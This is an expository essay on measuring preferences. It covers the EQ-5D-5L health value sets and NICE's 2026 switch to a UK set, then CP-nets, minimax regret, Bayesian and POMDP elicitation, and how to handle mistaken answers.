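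The England team published a defence rejecting the criticisms. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), which ran the study with the University of Sheffield, points out that a government-appointed advisory group oversaw it. According to OHE, this group included NICE staff and received reports on all the data and modelling. It also recommended publishing a single value set, to prevent people from choosing whichever version suited them.

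The review's findings remain contested, and the published paper gives some support to both sides. Average values fell as the states got worse, which suggests that most people understood the task, but the proportion of states people rated as worse than dead depended on who interviewed them. Reading zeros as "zero or less" is a sensible guess about what people meant, but another reasonable guess would have given different values for the worst states.

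NICE's *Position statement* of 2019 advised against using the England value set. Companies could still collect answers on the five-level questionnaire but had to convert them statistically to the old three-level values. NICE noted that the England study had been one of the first of its kind anywhere, and that quality control in the international protocol had since improved. NICE also backed a new valuation study, although its *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* had warned that this would be "time-consuming and expensive".

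The new study had far more supervision. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes a steering group of academics, officials and representatives of EuroQol, the foundation that develops the questionnaire. A separate team reviewed the protocol, checked the data at points fixed in advance and tested whether the modelling could be reproduced. The study used time trade-off with a representative sample of 1,200 adults from all four UK nations. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that participants could point out answers they would reconsider, and that the researchers left these out. The researchers then fitted a Tobit model, a form of regression suited to answers that pile up at the end of a scale.

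| | First UK set (1997) | England set (2017) | UK set (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States described | 243 | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| People interviewed | about 3,000 | 996 | 1,200 |
| Questions | Time trade-off | Time trade-off and choices between pairs | Time trade-off |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

The two newer sets use the same questionnaire, and most people in the UK live in England, yet the sets' values for the worst state differ by 0.28. Differences in data collection and modelling probably account for a good part of this gap, since opinions are unlikely to have changed so much in the years between the interviews. A larger sample would not have closed a gap caused by such differences.

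The choice matters most for people in poor health. Cheng and colleagues applied both sets to the answers of 7,169 adults in a 2017 health survey. The overall averages were almost the same, at 0.885 with the England set and 0.891 with the UK set. For people who called their health very bad, the averages were 0.313 and 0.243.

### What it costs to replace a table

NICE adopted the UK value set on 27 August 2026. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, and Cheng and colleagues report that it did so through an interim methods statement, which for now takes precedence over its manuals. The five-level questionnaire had by then existed for 17 years. For most of that time, researchers collected answers on it while NICE still valued them with preferences from the early 1990s. Moving from three levels to five required new interviews and a new model, and the dispute meant doing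 both twice.

Other countries must do this work too, because NICE and similar bodies want values from their own populations. By 2017 there were 25 value sets for the three-level questionnaire. Trinidad and Tobago had produced one in 2016 and could have converted it to five levels, but researchers interviewed 1,079 adults to create a new five-level set. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* reports that the new values differed from the converted ones by 0.157 on average, and that the number of states valued as worse than dead rose from 21 to 236. Conversion is cheaper, but in this case it would have been a poor substitute for new interviews.

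Studies can reduce recruitment costs by asking each participant to value more states. Yang, Katumba and colleagues (2021), in *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol*, asked each participant to value 20 states instead of ten, so they needed fewer people. The drawback is that a longer interview is more tiring.

A new table also changes which treatments look worth buying. The old and new UK sets give similar values to the worst state, but the new set generally gives higher values to the states between that and full health. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set* reports a mean value across all 3,125 states of 0.322 under the new set and 0.242 when NICE's former method converts the states to the old values.

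Suppose the old table values a patient's health at 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with it, and the new table values them at 0.7 and 0.88. Over ten years, the treatment gains 3 QALYs by the old values but only 1.8 by the new ones. If it costs £60,000, the cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to about £33,300, though only the table has changed. By contrast, a medicine that gives her two more years in the untreated state gains 1.4 QALYs instead of 1, so its cost per QALY falls.

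Researchers working for NICE found this pattern when they recalculated 39 past decisions:

| Type of medicine | Median change in cost per QALY gained |
| --- | --- |
| Cancer | 12% lower |
| Other conditions, longer life | 9% lower, with mixed results |
| Other conditions, no effect on length of life | 59% higher |

The last group included medicines for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of diseases, so the percentages are only a rough guide to NICE's overall work. Lamb, writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports a similar pattern in the association's own analysis of 71 appraisals and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an interest in approvals, but NICE also accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off.

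NICE had said in advance that the recalculation would not influence whether it adopted the new values. This makes sense, since otherwise it would be choosing values for the public's preferences according to which medicines those values favoured. In its April 2026 consultation, it proposed using the new values only for new evaluations and not reopening old guidance just because the table had changed. That avoids much work, but NICE may hold two similar medicines to different standards because it assessed one a few years before the other.

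### The average and the patient

Although a value set takes a lot of work to build, each patient it covers answers only five questions about her health. She answers none about her preferences, because the value set uses the public's average utilities in place of her own. In the hypothetical flight company, each user had to give 26 answers before the program could advise her.

There is a good argument for using a single table of values in public spending. Taxpayers fund the health service and any of them may need it, so they have a claim to decide what it should value. A single table also lets NICE compare a cancer drug with a migraine drug on the same scale. If each group of patients supplied its own values, a group could improve its chances of funding by exaggerating its condition. Devlin and colleagues found some differences in preferences between age groups, but defend a single value set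 because it makes decisions consistent across the population.

The argument has weak points even here. About two-thirds of the people in the England study had no experience of serious illness themselves, so they mostly had to imagine the states they were valuing. Adding up QALYs also assumes that the distance from being dead to full health counts the same for everyone, which nobody can check from people's answers. Cheng and colleagues note recent criticism of the method on these grounds. A health service can still decide to count everyone's healthy years equally, but that is a judgement about fairness and not something the interviews measured.

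The case for using the average is much weaker when a patient is choosing her own treatment. The England study aimed for about 100 valuations of each state because an earlier study had found that this gave standard errors between 0.01 for mild states and 0.06 for poor ones. With 100 answers, a standard error of 0.06 implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.06 × √100 = 0.6, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. Some of this variation is error, but Devlin and colleagues also saw groups of respondents who used the scale in very different ways, perhaps because they had different views about death. We can therefore know the average for a poor state quite precisely and still know little about how any one patient would value it.

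A woman with severe pain and severe difficulty walking might have to choose between two treatments, one that would reduce her pain to slight and one that would do the same for her difficulty walking. By the England table, relieving the pain is worth 0.276 − 0.063 = 0.213 and improving her mobility is worth 0.207 − 0.058 = 0.149, so she should choose the first treatment. But if she would put up with the pain to work in her garden again, the first treatment is the wrong choice for her. Her doctor can find this out by asking which of the two problems she would rather be rid of, without asking her to trade away any years of life.

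## Do qualitative preference statements ask less of people?

A patient can say which of two problems she would rather be rid of without giving a number. People usually state preferences this way. They say they like direct flights or would rather avoid an operation, and they leave out the exceptions and anything they have not thought about. A utility function cannot directly represent such a statement, because it scores complete outcomes one at a time, whereas "direct flights are better" covers thousands of outcomes without specifying an amount.

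Qualitative decision theory, the field the retirement example came from, starts from these remarks. Its advocates argue that a person should be able to make a few general statements, get some advice, and add or withdraw statements later. The psychological evidence gives this some support, because people's answers were least reliable when they had to judge how much better one outcome was than another.

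### What "all else being equal" means

A program needs an exact meaning for "direct flights are better". Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, prove that if it means every direct flight is at least as good as every connecting flight, two such statements can force a person to be indifferent between flights she may want to rank. Suppose the traveller says that cheap flights are better than expensive ones and short flights are better than long ones. The connecting flight to Lisbon is cheap and long, and the direct flight is expensive and short. The first statement makes the connecting flight at least as good as the direct one, and the second makes the direct flight at least as good as the connecting one. She must therefore find them equally good, and she can't add later that she prefers one of them. However many such statements she makes, flights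 fall into only three grades: good in every respect, good in none, and everything in between.

Doyle and Wellman therefore use a weaker reading, called ceteris paribus, which is Latin for "other things being equal". The statement that property p is at least as good as property q means:

ω ≿ ω′ whenever ω has p but not q, ω′ has q but not p, and ω and ω′ are otherwise the same

Here ω and ω′ are outcomes, and ≿ means "at least as good as". Outcomes usually count as "otherwise the same" if they have the same levels on all the other attributes.

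McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, gives the example of someone who prefers programming tutors with an A in software engineering, other things being equal. A tutor with the A then ranks above an otherwise identical tutor without it. The statement does not rank the first tutor against one who lacks the A but has graduated and can work on Tuesdays.

Such a weak statement can leave comparisons that look obvious undecided. If the only twenty-hour flight is also the only expensive one, no other flight has the same price or duration, so "cheaper is better" and "shorter is better" leave it unranked, even though it is the worst on both. Doyle and Wellman, who describe the same problem with height and weight, suggest including imaginary outcomes. Here, one could add a twenty-hour flight at a moderate price. It is worse than a six-hour flight at that price and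 better than the expensive twenty-hour flight, so the six-hour flight must be better than the expensive one.

### A dinner in five rows

A CP-net is a graph of ceteris paribus preferences in which the preferred level of one attribute may depend on others. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, illustrate the idea with a dinner that has three attributes. The diner prefers meat to fish, doesn't want two fish courses, and chooses the wine to go with the soup:

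| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main course | None | Meat over fish |
| Soup | Meat as the main course | Fish soup over vegetable soup |
| Soup | Fish as the main course | Vegetable soup over fish soup |
| Wine | Fish soup | White over red |
| Wine | Vegetable soup | Red over white |

The main course is a parent of the soup, and the soup is a parent of the wine. A program can compare two dinners by looking for a series of improvements, each of which changes one attribute. It might start with fish, vegetable soup and white wine:

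1. Change the wine to red, which is better with vegetable soup.
2. Change the main course to meat, which is always better.
3. Change the soup to fish soup, which is better with meat.

The result is meat, fish soup and red wine. The diner must therefore prefer this dinner to the first one, although the two differ in every attribute and nobody asked her to compare them.

The table doesn't rank every pair of dinners. For example, it doesn't rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first has the better main course, but its soup is wrong for meat and its wine is wrong for the soup. The second has the worse main course, but its soup suits the fish and its wine suits the soup. No series of improvements leads from either dinner to the other, so the diner could prefer either one without contradicting herself.

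This is the only one of the 28 possible pairs of the eight dinners that the statements leave unranked, so the example is unusually favourable. If the three preferences did not depend on each other, the statements would rank one dinner above another only if it was at least as good on every attribute, and they would rank 19 of the 28 pairs. With ten independent yes-or-no attributes, they would rank only about 11% of all pairs.

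The dinner example does better because its conditions imply an order of importance. Meat with fish soup and red wine, which has the wrong wine, is preferred to meat with vegetable soup and red wine, which has the wrong soup. The right soup therefore matters more than the right wine. The diner never said so directly, and Boutilier and colleagues call this consequence somewhat surprising.

### Counting the questions

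Each row of the table is one question the diner must answer. An attribute with two levels and k two-level parents needs 2ᵏ rows, one for each combination of the parents' levels. If the colour of a shirt depends on the colours of the jacket and the trousers, the shirt needs four rows, and with ten parents it would need 1,024.

For a whole net with no cycles, the analyst can list the attributes so that parents always come before the attributes that depend on them. The first has no parents, the second has at most one, and so on up to the limit of k. For n attributes, the largest possible number of rows is

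(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹) + (n − k) × 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ − 1 + (n − k) × 2ᵏ

Ten attributes need at most 19 rows if each has at most one parent, 35 with two parents, and 1,023 with no limit.

These counts assume that the analyst already knows which attributes are parents of which. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies how many questions a program needs when it must learn this too. The paper calculates the VC dimension, which is the largest number of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers fits some net. For acyclic nets of two-level attributes, the VC dimension is exactly 2ⁿ − 1 if there is no limit on parents, and at least the number given by the formula above if there is a limit. By a known theorem, a program needs at least 0.415 times the VC dimension in questions in the worst case. For ten attributes with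 no limit on parents, that is at least 425 questions.

The number of questions needed also depends on their type. Alanazi and colleagues describe a method by Koriche and Zanuttini in which this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Besides asking for simple comparisons, the program proposes a complete net and asks for an example that contradicts it. Few diners could check a net of ten attributes. Alanazi and colleagues instead use only comparisons between outcomes that differ in one attribute. Their method is close to the best possible for such questions, but they argue that no method limited to these comparisons can achieve logarithmic growth. They also adapt their method to handle some wrong or missing answers.

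Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes form a chain in which each depends on the one before. The CP-net has 19 rows, and a GAI utility function with nine overlapping pairs has 18 free numbers, so the qualitative model doesn't need fewer answers than the numerical one. Its advantage is that each answer takes a single choice, whereas the traveller had to make several choices to find the 0.85 for her direct flight.

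### Statements that contradict each other

Easy statements can still have consequences that the person did not intend. Suppose a diner says that she doesn't mind whether she has meat or fish, but wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. This sounds perfectly sensible. Yet if "doesn't mind" holds with all else equal, then:

meat and red ≻ meat and white ∼ fish and white ≻ fish and red ∼ meat and red

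Here ≻ means "better than" and ∼ means "equally good". The diner prefers meat with red wine to itself. She probably meant that she would be happy with either main course as long as the wine matched. For this reason, Boutilier and colleagues warn users to be careful with statements of indifference.

Expressing her real preference requires a cycle, in which the choice of wine depends on the main course and the choice of main course depends on the wine. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) uses this case to show that nets without cycles cannot express some simple preferences. However, statements in a cycle may contradict each other, whereas Boutilier and colleagues prove that some ranking always fits the statements in a net without cycles. For example, a diner might prefer red wine with meat and white with fish, but prefer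 fish if the wine is red and meat if it is white. Starting from meat and red wine, she would prefer to change to fish, then to white wine, then to meat, and then back to red.

Boutilier and colleagues reply that cycles are seldom needed. They found it hard to think of natural examples in many fields, and an analyst can often merge two attributes, such as main course and wine, into a single attribute with four levels. This works for one dinner, but the tables grow with every merger, and the diner again has to compare combinations.

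Exceptions cause a similar problem. If a person says "I prefer red wine" and later adds "but white with fish", a listener takes the second statement as an exception. Under the strict ceteris paribus reading, the two statements conflict, because the first already covers dinners with fish. The program has to replace the general statement with a conditional one, or also apply the principle that specific statements override general ones.

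### Comparing outcomes and computing utilities

Finding the best outcome in a net without cycles is easy. The program starts with the attributes that have no parents and gives each attribute its preferred level in turn. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the program sets the main course to fish and then chooses vegetable soup and red wine. It can also quickly sort a list of outcomes into an order that doesn't contradict the net. That may be enough for a shop that wants to show its most promising products first, although the customer may not prefer the first product to the second.

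Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder. Boutilier and colleagues describe a chain of five yes-or-no attributes and two outcomes that differ in three of them. The only series of improvements from one to the other takes nine steps, because some attributes have to change and then change back.

For general CP-nets, Goldsmith and colleagues prove that comparing outcomes and checking for contradictions are both PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. The proof treats each improvement as an action in a plan, with the levels of the parents as conditions for taking it, so a fast way to compare outcomes would also solve hard planning problems. Boutilier and colleagues show that some types of comparison are NP-complete even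 in CP-nets without cycles, which also makes a generally fast method unlikely.

These results concern the worst case. A computer can search all 4,096 outcomes of the diner's twelve yes-or-no attributes, so the results matter little there. They are a more serious concern for problems like car rental, with its 62 billion configurations. Laing (2020) still names comparing pairs of outcomes as one of two obstacles to using CP-nets in practice, along with learning a net from observed choices.

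Another approach is to turn the statements into numbers once and then compare the numbers. McGeachie does this with a graph that has a point for every outcome and arrows from better outcomes to worse ones. One of his methods scores each outcome by counting the points on the longest path that starts from it. In the dinner example, the best outcome scores 7, the next two score 6 and 5, the two unranked dinners score 4 each, and the rest score 3, 2 and 1. Another method gives every outcome a different number, so one of the unranked dinners scores higher than the other even though the diner's statements don't favour it.

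With n yes-or-no attributes, the graph has 2ⁿ points, so building it can take exponential time. Thirty attributes give more than a billion points. McGeachie reduces the work by splitting the attributes into groups that are utility independent of one another. In his detailed example, nine attributes fall into five groups whose graphs have 22 points in total instead of 512. He then has to find weights that combine the groups without violating any of the statements.

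The resulting numbers only rank the dinners. An even chance of the best and worst dinners would average (7 + 1)/2 = 4, the same score as fish with vegetable soup and red wine, but the diner hasn't suggested that she finds this gamble and that dinner equally good. McGeachie's thesis does not cover uncertain outcomes, so his functions are not meant for calculating expected utility.

### Do people's preferences fit a CP-net?

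Allen, Chen and colleagues observe in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* that researchers usually choose a preference model assuming it can describe people accurately. Direct tests of that assumption are hard to find for CP-nets. Boutilier and colleagues call conditional statements "arguably quite natural". They cite a shopping website that asked for similar but unconditional preferences, and their experience with systems that arrange web pages and medical documents.

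In the holiday experiment by Pommeranz and colleagues, about a third of the participants showed signs of a dependence between features, which a CP-net can represent but a separate ranking for each feature cannot. The task that revealed this dependence had participants change one feature at a time, and they found it harder than ranking the features separately. This is indirect evidence that comparisons in context may be harder for people than their simple wording suggests.

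A better test would build a net from one set of answers and use it to predict new choices between outcomes that differ in several attributes. It would also have to report how many pairs the net left unranked, since a net that ranks very few pairs will rarely be wrong.

### What an ordering cannot trade

Craig Boutilier, who helped develop CP-nets, and Darius Braziunas object that an ordering cannot show how to trade quality against price or risk. The traveller might prefer business class to economy and a lower fare to a higher one, all else being equal. These two statements don't settle if she should buy an upgrade, whether it costs $20 or $2,000.

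Boutilier and colleagues mention an extension, called TCP-nets, that adds statements about importance. For example, a traveller might care more about a better seat than about her preferred airline when she flies at night. These statements rank more pairs, but they don't specify how much more important one attribute is than another, which trade-offs against money require. If the seat is more important than the fare, she should pay the $2,000, and if the fare is more important, she should refuse an upgrade that costs one dollar. Under risk, even a complete ranking is not enough. The two travellers to Lisbon ranked the same journeys in the same order but needed different tickets.

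But many decisions don't involve such a trade. The diner may have a fixed-price menu, where every dinner costs the same and the kitchen can serve what she orders. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a doctor specifies how a medical record should appear on a screen. If the reader zooms in on one of the record's four CT images, the program changes how it displays the X-ray and summarizes the notes. The doctor doesn't need to say how much better one layout is than another. When a net leaves only two options unranked, the program can prompt the person to choose the one they prefer.

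Advocates of qualitative methods mostly accept that practical decisions tend to involve trade-offs, and they propose using numbers where general statements don't settle the decision. In Wellman's aneurysm case, one general statement ruled out all but three strategies, so the harder questions about the patient's attitude to risk mattered only for choosing among those three.

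## How much of a utility function does a good decision need?

Even when a decision depends on numbers, a program may not need all of them. In their 2008 article, Braziunas and Boutilier describe a traveller choosing between two flights. Her answers so far show that flight A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to her and flight B between $980 and $1,200. They don't show which one she prefers, because A could be worth $1,000 and B only $980. In that worst case, she would lose $20 by taking B. If answering more questions would take more than $20 worth of her time and trouble, the program should stop asking and recommend B.

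This approach is called partial elicitation. The program asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve the choice enough to justify asking. Judging this requires numbers. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) points out that a program that knows only that another option "may be preferred" cannot determine whether the user stands to lose $20 or $200.

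Ha and Haddawy tried the idea on 1,022 plans for testing and treating clots in the deep veins. The plans differed in cost and in their risks of death, bleeding and a clot reaching the lungs. The program assumed an additive utility function and had a way to score each attribute, but it didn't have the scaling constants. It could still drop any plan that another plan matched or beat on every attribute, which left 91. It then picked out the two attributes that ranked the remaining plans most differently, bleeding and clots in the lungs. A question about their relative importance cut the list to 25 plans, and a similar question about death cut it to four.

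In simulations, choosing the pair of attributes this way eliminated 89% as many plans as the best possible pair would have, compared with 65% for a random pair. The medical example shows a less impressive saving in questions. Ha and Haddawy admit in a footnote that the answers had by then fixed all four constants, so the program could have named the single best plan.

### Choosing by the worst case

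Braziunas and Boutilier use three flights to compare two ways of choosing with an incomplete utility function. Suppose the traveller's answers leave two possibilities, u₁ and u₂. The regret of a flight is the amount by which it falls short of the best flight under the same utility function:

| Flight | Worth under u₁ | Worth under u₂ | Regret under u₁ | Regret under u₂ | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
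| A | $400 | $350 | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| B | $200 | $650 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| C | $300 | $600 | $100 | $50 | $100 |

Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is C, although C is not the best flight under either utility function. In general, if U is the set of utility functions that fit the answers, the largest regret of option x is

MR(x) = max over u in U and options x′ of [u(x′) − u(x)]

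"Regret" here means the most the traveller could lose because of the program's incomplete information, not how she will feel. It also limits what she could gain from more questions. If she already has C, further questions can gain her at most $100.

Critics of minimax regret consider it too cautious. A stranger fault is that adding an option it doesn't recommend can change which of the other options it does recommend. Suppose we add a flight D that is worth $650 under u₁ and nothing under u₂. The best flight under u₁ is now worth $650, so the largest regret of C rises to $350 and that of B to $450. A's is still $300, and D's is $650. The rule now picks A instead of C, even though adding D gives the program no new information about her preferences.

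Boutilier and colleagues accept that the rule has such problems but value its guarantee. They mention companies that use automated elicitation when buying from suppliers. These clients want a limit on how much more money they could have saved, rather than an assurance that they have probably got nearly the best deal.

### Choosing by the average

If the program can say how likely each utility function is, it can average over them. Suppose u₁ has a probability of 0.6 and u₂ a probability of 0.4:

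- Flight A is worth 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 350 = $380.
- Flight B is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 650 = $380.
- Flight C is worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 600 = $420.

The program again recommends C. Adding flight D would not change this, because D is worth only 0.6 × 650 = $390.

Probabilities also let the program calculate how much a question is worth. If it could learn for certain which utility function was the traveller's, it would choose A under u₁ and B under u₂, for an average of 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 650 = $500. Perfect information is therefore worth 500 − 420 = $80. Real answers provide less information. Braziunas and Boutilier's sample question has an expected value of $44. A question would be worth this much if, for example, a traveller with u₁ would say yes 90% of the time and one with u₂ would say yes 20% of the time.

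A yes has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. By Bayes's rule, it raises the probability of u₁ to 0.54/0.62, or about 87%, which makes flight A the best choice, at about $394. A no has a probability of 0.38 and raises the probability of u₂ to about 84%, which makes B the best choice, at about $579. The expected value with the question is 0.62 × 394 + 0.38 × 579 = $464, or $44 more than without it. The program should ask if the attention she needs to answer is worth less than $44 to her. Somebody has to put a value on that attention, and the experiments below mostly use a stopping threshold instead.

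### Narrowing the bounds

Boutilier and colleagues built their algorithm around minimax regret. It stores a lower and an upper bound for every number in a GAI utility function and repeats three steps:

1. Find the option with the smallest largest regret, and the rival that could beat it by that amount.
2. Stop if the regret is small enough.
3. Otherwise, ask whether one of the unknown numbers lies above the midpoint of its bounds, and move one bound to the midpoint.

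In the opening example, the current choice is B and the rival is A. The program's bounds are $220 apart for B and $200 apart for A, so it asks about B, the less certain of the two, and whether it is worth more than $1,090. If she says yes, B must be better than A, and the regret falls to zero. If she says no, the upper bound on B falls but the regret stays at $20.

This way of choosing questions considers only the current choice and its strongest rival. A simpler rule is to ask about whichever number in the whole model has the widest bounds. This guarantees steady progress, since it will eventually halve every gap, but it wastes questions on features that no available product has.

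The researchers compared several rules on a version of the car-rental problem and on a house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations. They ran 45 trials of each. A computer drew a utility function at random and used it to answer every question.

| Problem | Largest possible loss at the start | Later in the interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting a car | 18% of the best option's utility | under 2% after 80 questions |
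| Buying a house | 40% | under 5% after about 120 questions |

These figures are for the rule that considers the current choice and its rival. They are guaranteed upper limits, so the simulated customers' actual losses could not have been larger. The rule based on the widest bounds did much worse. Finding the exact minimax solution took 83 seconds per question in the car problem, but limiting the calculation to five seconds produced questions that were just as good.

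The paper gives the size of the car model as 435 numbers in one place and 150 in another. Either way, 80 yes-or-no answers are far too few to determine them all, which supports the idea that a good decision doesn't need a complete utility function. But 80 questions about gambles is a long interview for someone who wants a car for the weekend. Boutilier and colleagues think that many questions is more reasonable for high-stakes decisions.

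### Updating a probability distribution

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies a probabilistic method to the prenatal tests. The program starts with a probability distribution over a woman's utilities, estimated from other women. It finds the best strategy for the average utilities. This strategy also has the highest average expected utility across the distribution, because expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes. The program then draws many possible utility functions from the distribution, works out how much a woman with each one would lose by following this strategy instead of the one best for her, and averages the losses. If the average is below a threshold, it stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest expected value of information, updates the distribution, and starts again.

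Each question is a standard gamble with a single probability, so the program doesn't look for the point where the user finds the two options equally good. It doesn't need that point to make a recommendation. For the traveller to Lisbon, the connecting flight has an expected utility of 0.9. Suppose the program treats her utility for the direct flight as equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. The average is 0.8, so it recommends the connection.

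Asking whether her utility for the direct flight is above 0.8 would halve the range but be worth nothing, because a yes would only raise the average to 0.9, the same as the connection. Asking whether it is above 0.9 is worth 0.05/4 = 0.0125, because she says yes a quarter of the time, which raises the average to 0.95, and switching then gains her 0.05. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best probability to ask about is always one at which two strategies tie, so the program has only a short list of questions to evaluate for each outcome.

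They tested the method on the utilities of 51 women from the earlier prenatal study, using four-fifths of the women to estimate the distribution and the rest as patients. The answers came from each woman's recorded utilities. The model had 108 outcomes. The ranges below cover different ages of the mother, because age affects the chance of Down's syndrome:

| | Looser stopping threshold | Stricter stopping threshold |
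| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A doctor could ask this many questions in an ordinary appointment, whereas the women in the original study had valued about ten outcomes an hour. The questions were also relatively easy. The probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have found the options equally good, but by the third question this distance had shrunk to 0.13.

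Although the average loss was small, at least one woman would have received advice that lowered her utility by 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance from the worst outcome to the best. The stricter threshold reduced this risk but required a few more questions. The sample is small, and the researchers had too little data to estimate how a woman's utilities for different outcomes were related, so they had to treat them as unrelated. Even so, this is better evidence than the car-rental simulations, because the utilities came from real people facing this decision.

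### One question at a time, or a whole sequence

Both algorithms choose the next question as if it were the last. This can lead to very poor choices of question when two answers are useful together but neither is useful alone. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes, six of which form a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes in the ring have utilities between 0.9 and 1 for the user, and the other four have utilities between 0 and 0.1. Any of the six neighbouring pairs could be the one she values highly. For each pair, there is an option that gives an even chance of either outcome. There is also a safe option that always gives the seventh outcome, which has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

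If the program asks no questions, the safe option is best, with an average utility of 0.75. If it asks about one outcome in the ring and learns that she loves it, two pairs are still possible. A bet on one of them is right half the time, for a utility of 0.95. Otherwise she loves only one of the two outcomes, for a utility of 0.5. The average is 0.725, so the safe option is still better. If she doesn't love the outcome, four pairs remain and any bet is worse. No single answer can change the recommendation, so a program that looks only one question ahead gives every question a value of zero and asks none.

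Yet if her answers are correct, two or three well-chosen questions always identify the pair and raise her utility to 0.95. In Boutilier's example each question subtracts 0.02, so the questions subtract at most 0.06 from a gain of 0.20.

To find such sequences, Boutilier treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for planning successive actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function. The actions are asking a question, which carries a penalty, and making the final recommendation, which ends the process. The value of a question includes the possible benefit of the questions after it.

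The difficulty is computation, because the program has to plan for every state of belief it might reach. An approximate solution for a problem with only four outcomes took more than three hours on a computer of the time, although choosing each question during an interview then took a fraction of a second. The approximations were also rough, and Boutilier reports that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. He describes the results as preliminary. They are best read as proof that looking one step ahead can fail, not as evidence of how often it fails in real decisions. In the small random problems of the 2006 experiments, rules that look at most one step ahead still reduced regret quickly.

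### When an answer is wrong

The simulated car renters never made a mistake, but real people do, and some choose differently when they face the same question twice. Suppose flight B is worth $1,150 to the traveller, but when asked whether it is worth more than $1,090, she misreads the question and says no. The program then puts B's value between $980 and $1,090, and all its later questions about B fall inside that range. She truthfully answers "more" each time, so the bounds close in on $1,090. The program reports ever smaller regret, although it has excluded the true value.

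Nothing in her answers reveals the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues designed their questions so that no answer can contradict an earlier one, which makes the interview run smoothly but removes a way of catching errors. Comparisons between whole options can expose a contradiction. In Ha and Haddawy's *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (1999), each comparison becomes an inequality that the scaling constants must satisfy. If she contradicts herself, no set of constants may satisfy all the inequalities. The program then detects the contradiction, but Ha and Haddawy had no method for deciding which statement to drop.

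Many mistakes do less harm than the traveller's. People answer least reliably when they value the options almost equally, and a wrong answer then excludes the true value by only a small margin. A misread question or a biased method can produce much larger errors.

Using probabilities does not by itself solve the problem, because a program can still treat each answer as certainly true, as the one for prenatal tests did. Boutilier's 2002 model allowed a 3% probability that an answer was wrong. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely and the user answers wrongly. The probability of the true one falls from 50% to 3%, rather than to zero. A correct answer to a similar question brings it back to 50%, and another raises it to 97%. The probability recovers this way only if mistakes are independent. If the wording misleads the user in the same way every time, the program becomes more and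 more confident of the wrong function.

Some recent work still assumes perfect answers. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a method that shows the user only a few attributes at a time and lets her say that none of them matters, but it assumes a fixed utility function and consistent responses. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) makes a similar assumption, though it also describes a program by Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) that can reverse a limited number of past answers if they don't fit the rest.

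*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) takes a similar approach and allows a fixed share of the comparisons to be wrong. With 40 comparisons and a share of 5%, for example, the program would keep any preference function that contradicts no more than two of them. It would exclude the true function less often but need more questions to narrow the choice. The paper also gives an example in which the person answers accurately but the analyst uses the wrong model. Her choices follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. If the analyst assumes she maximises expected utility, the true preference function drops out of the set. An allowance for wrong answers is not designed to correct an error in the analyst's theory.

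Tests with simulated noise suggest that tolerating errors in people's answers can be worthwhile. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) compares ways of learning how people would weigh the criteria for allocating donor hearts. Its method needed fewer questions than minimax regret and about as many as its closest rival. With noisy answers, its estimates of the weights had 30% less error than the rival's, a main reason the researchers used it in their study with real stakeholders. A smaller error in the weights does not always lead to a better decision, since many different weights can lead to the same choice.

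*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) measures the loss in the final choice instead. It compares a new way of choosing questions with an older one under the same stopping rule, at two problem sizes and three levels of noise. The new method had lower average regret in all six cases, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for the larger problem with the most noise, where the new method's regret was 0.71 points lower. The choice between two sensible methods may therefore matter little when answers are fairly accurate.

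### Where the starting point comes from

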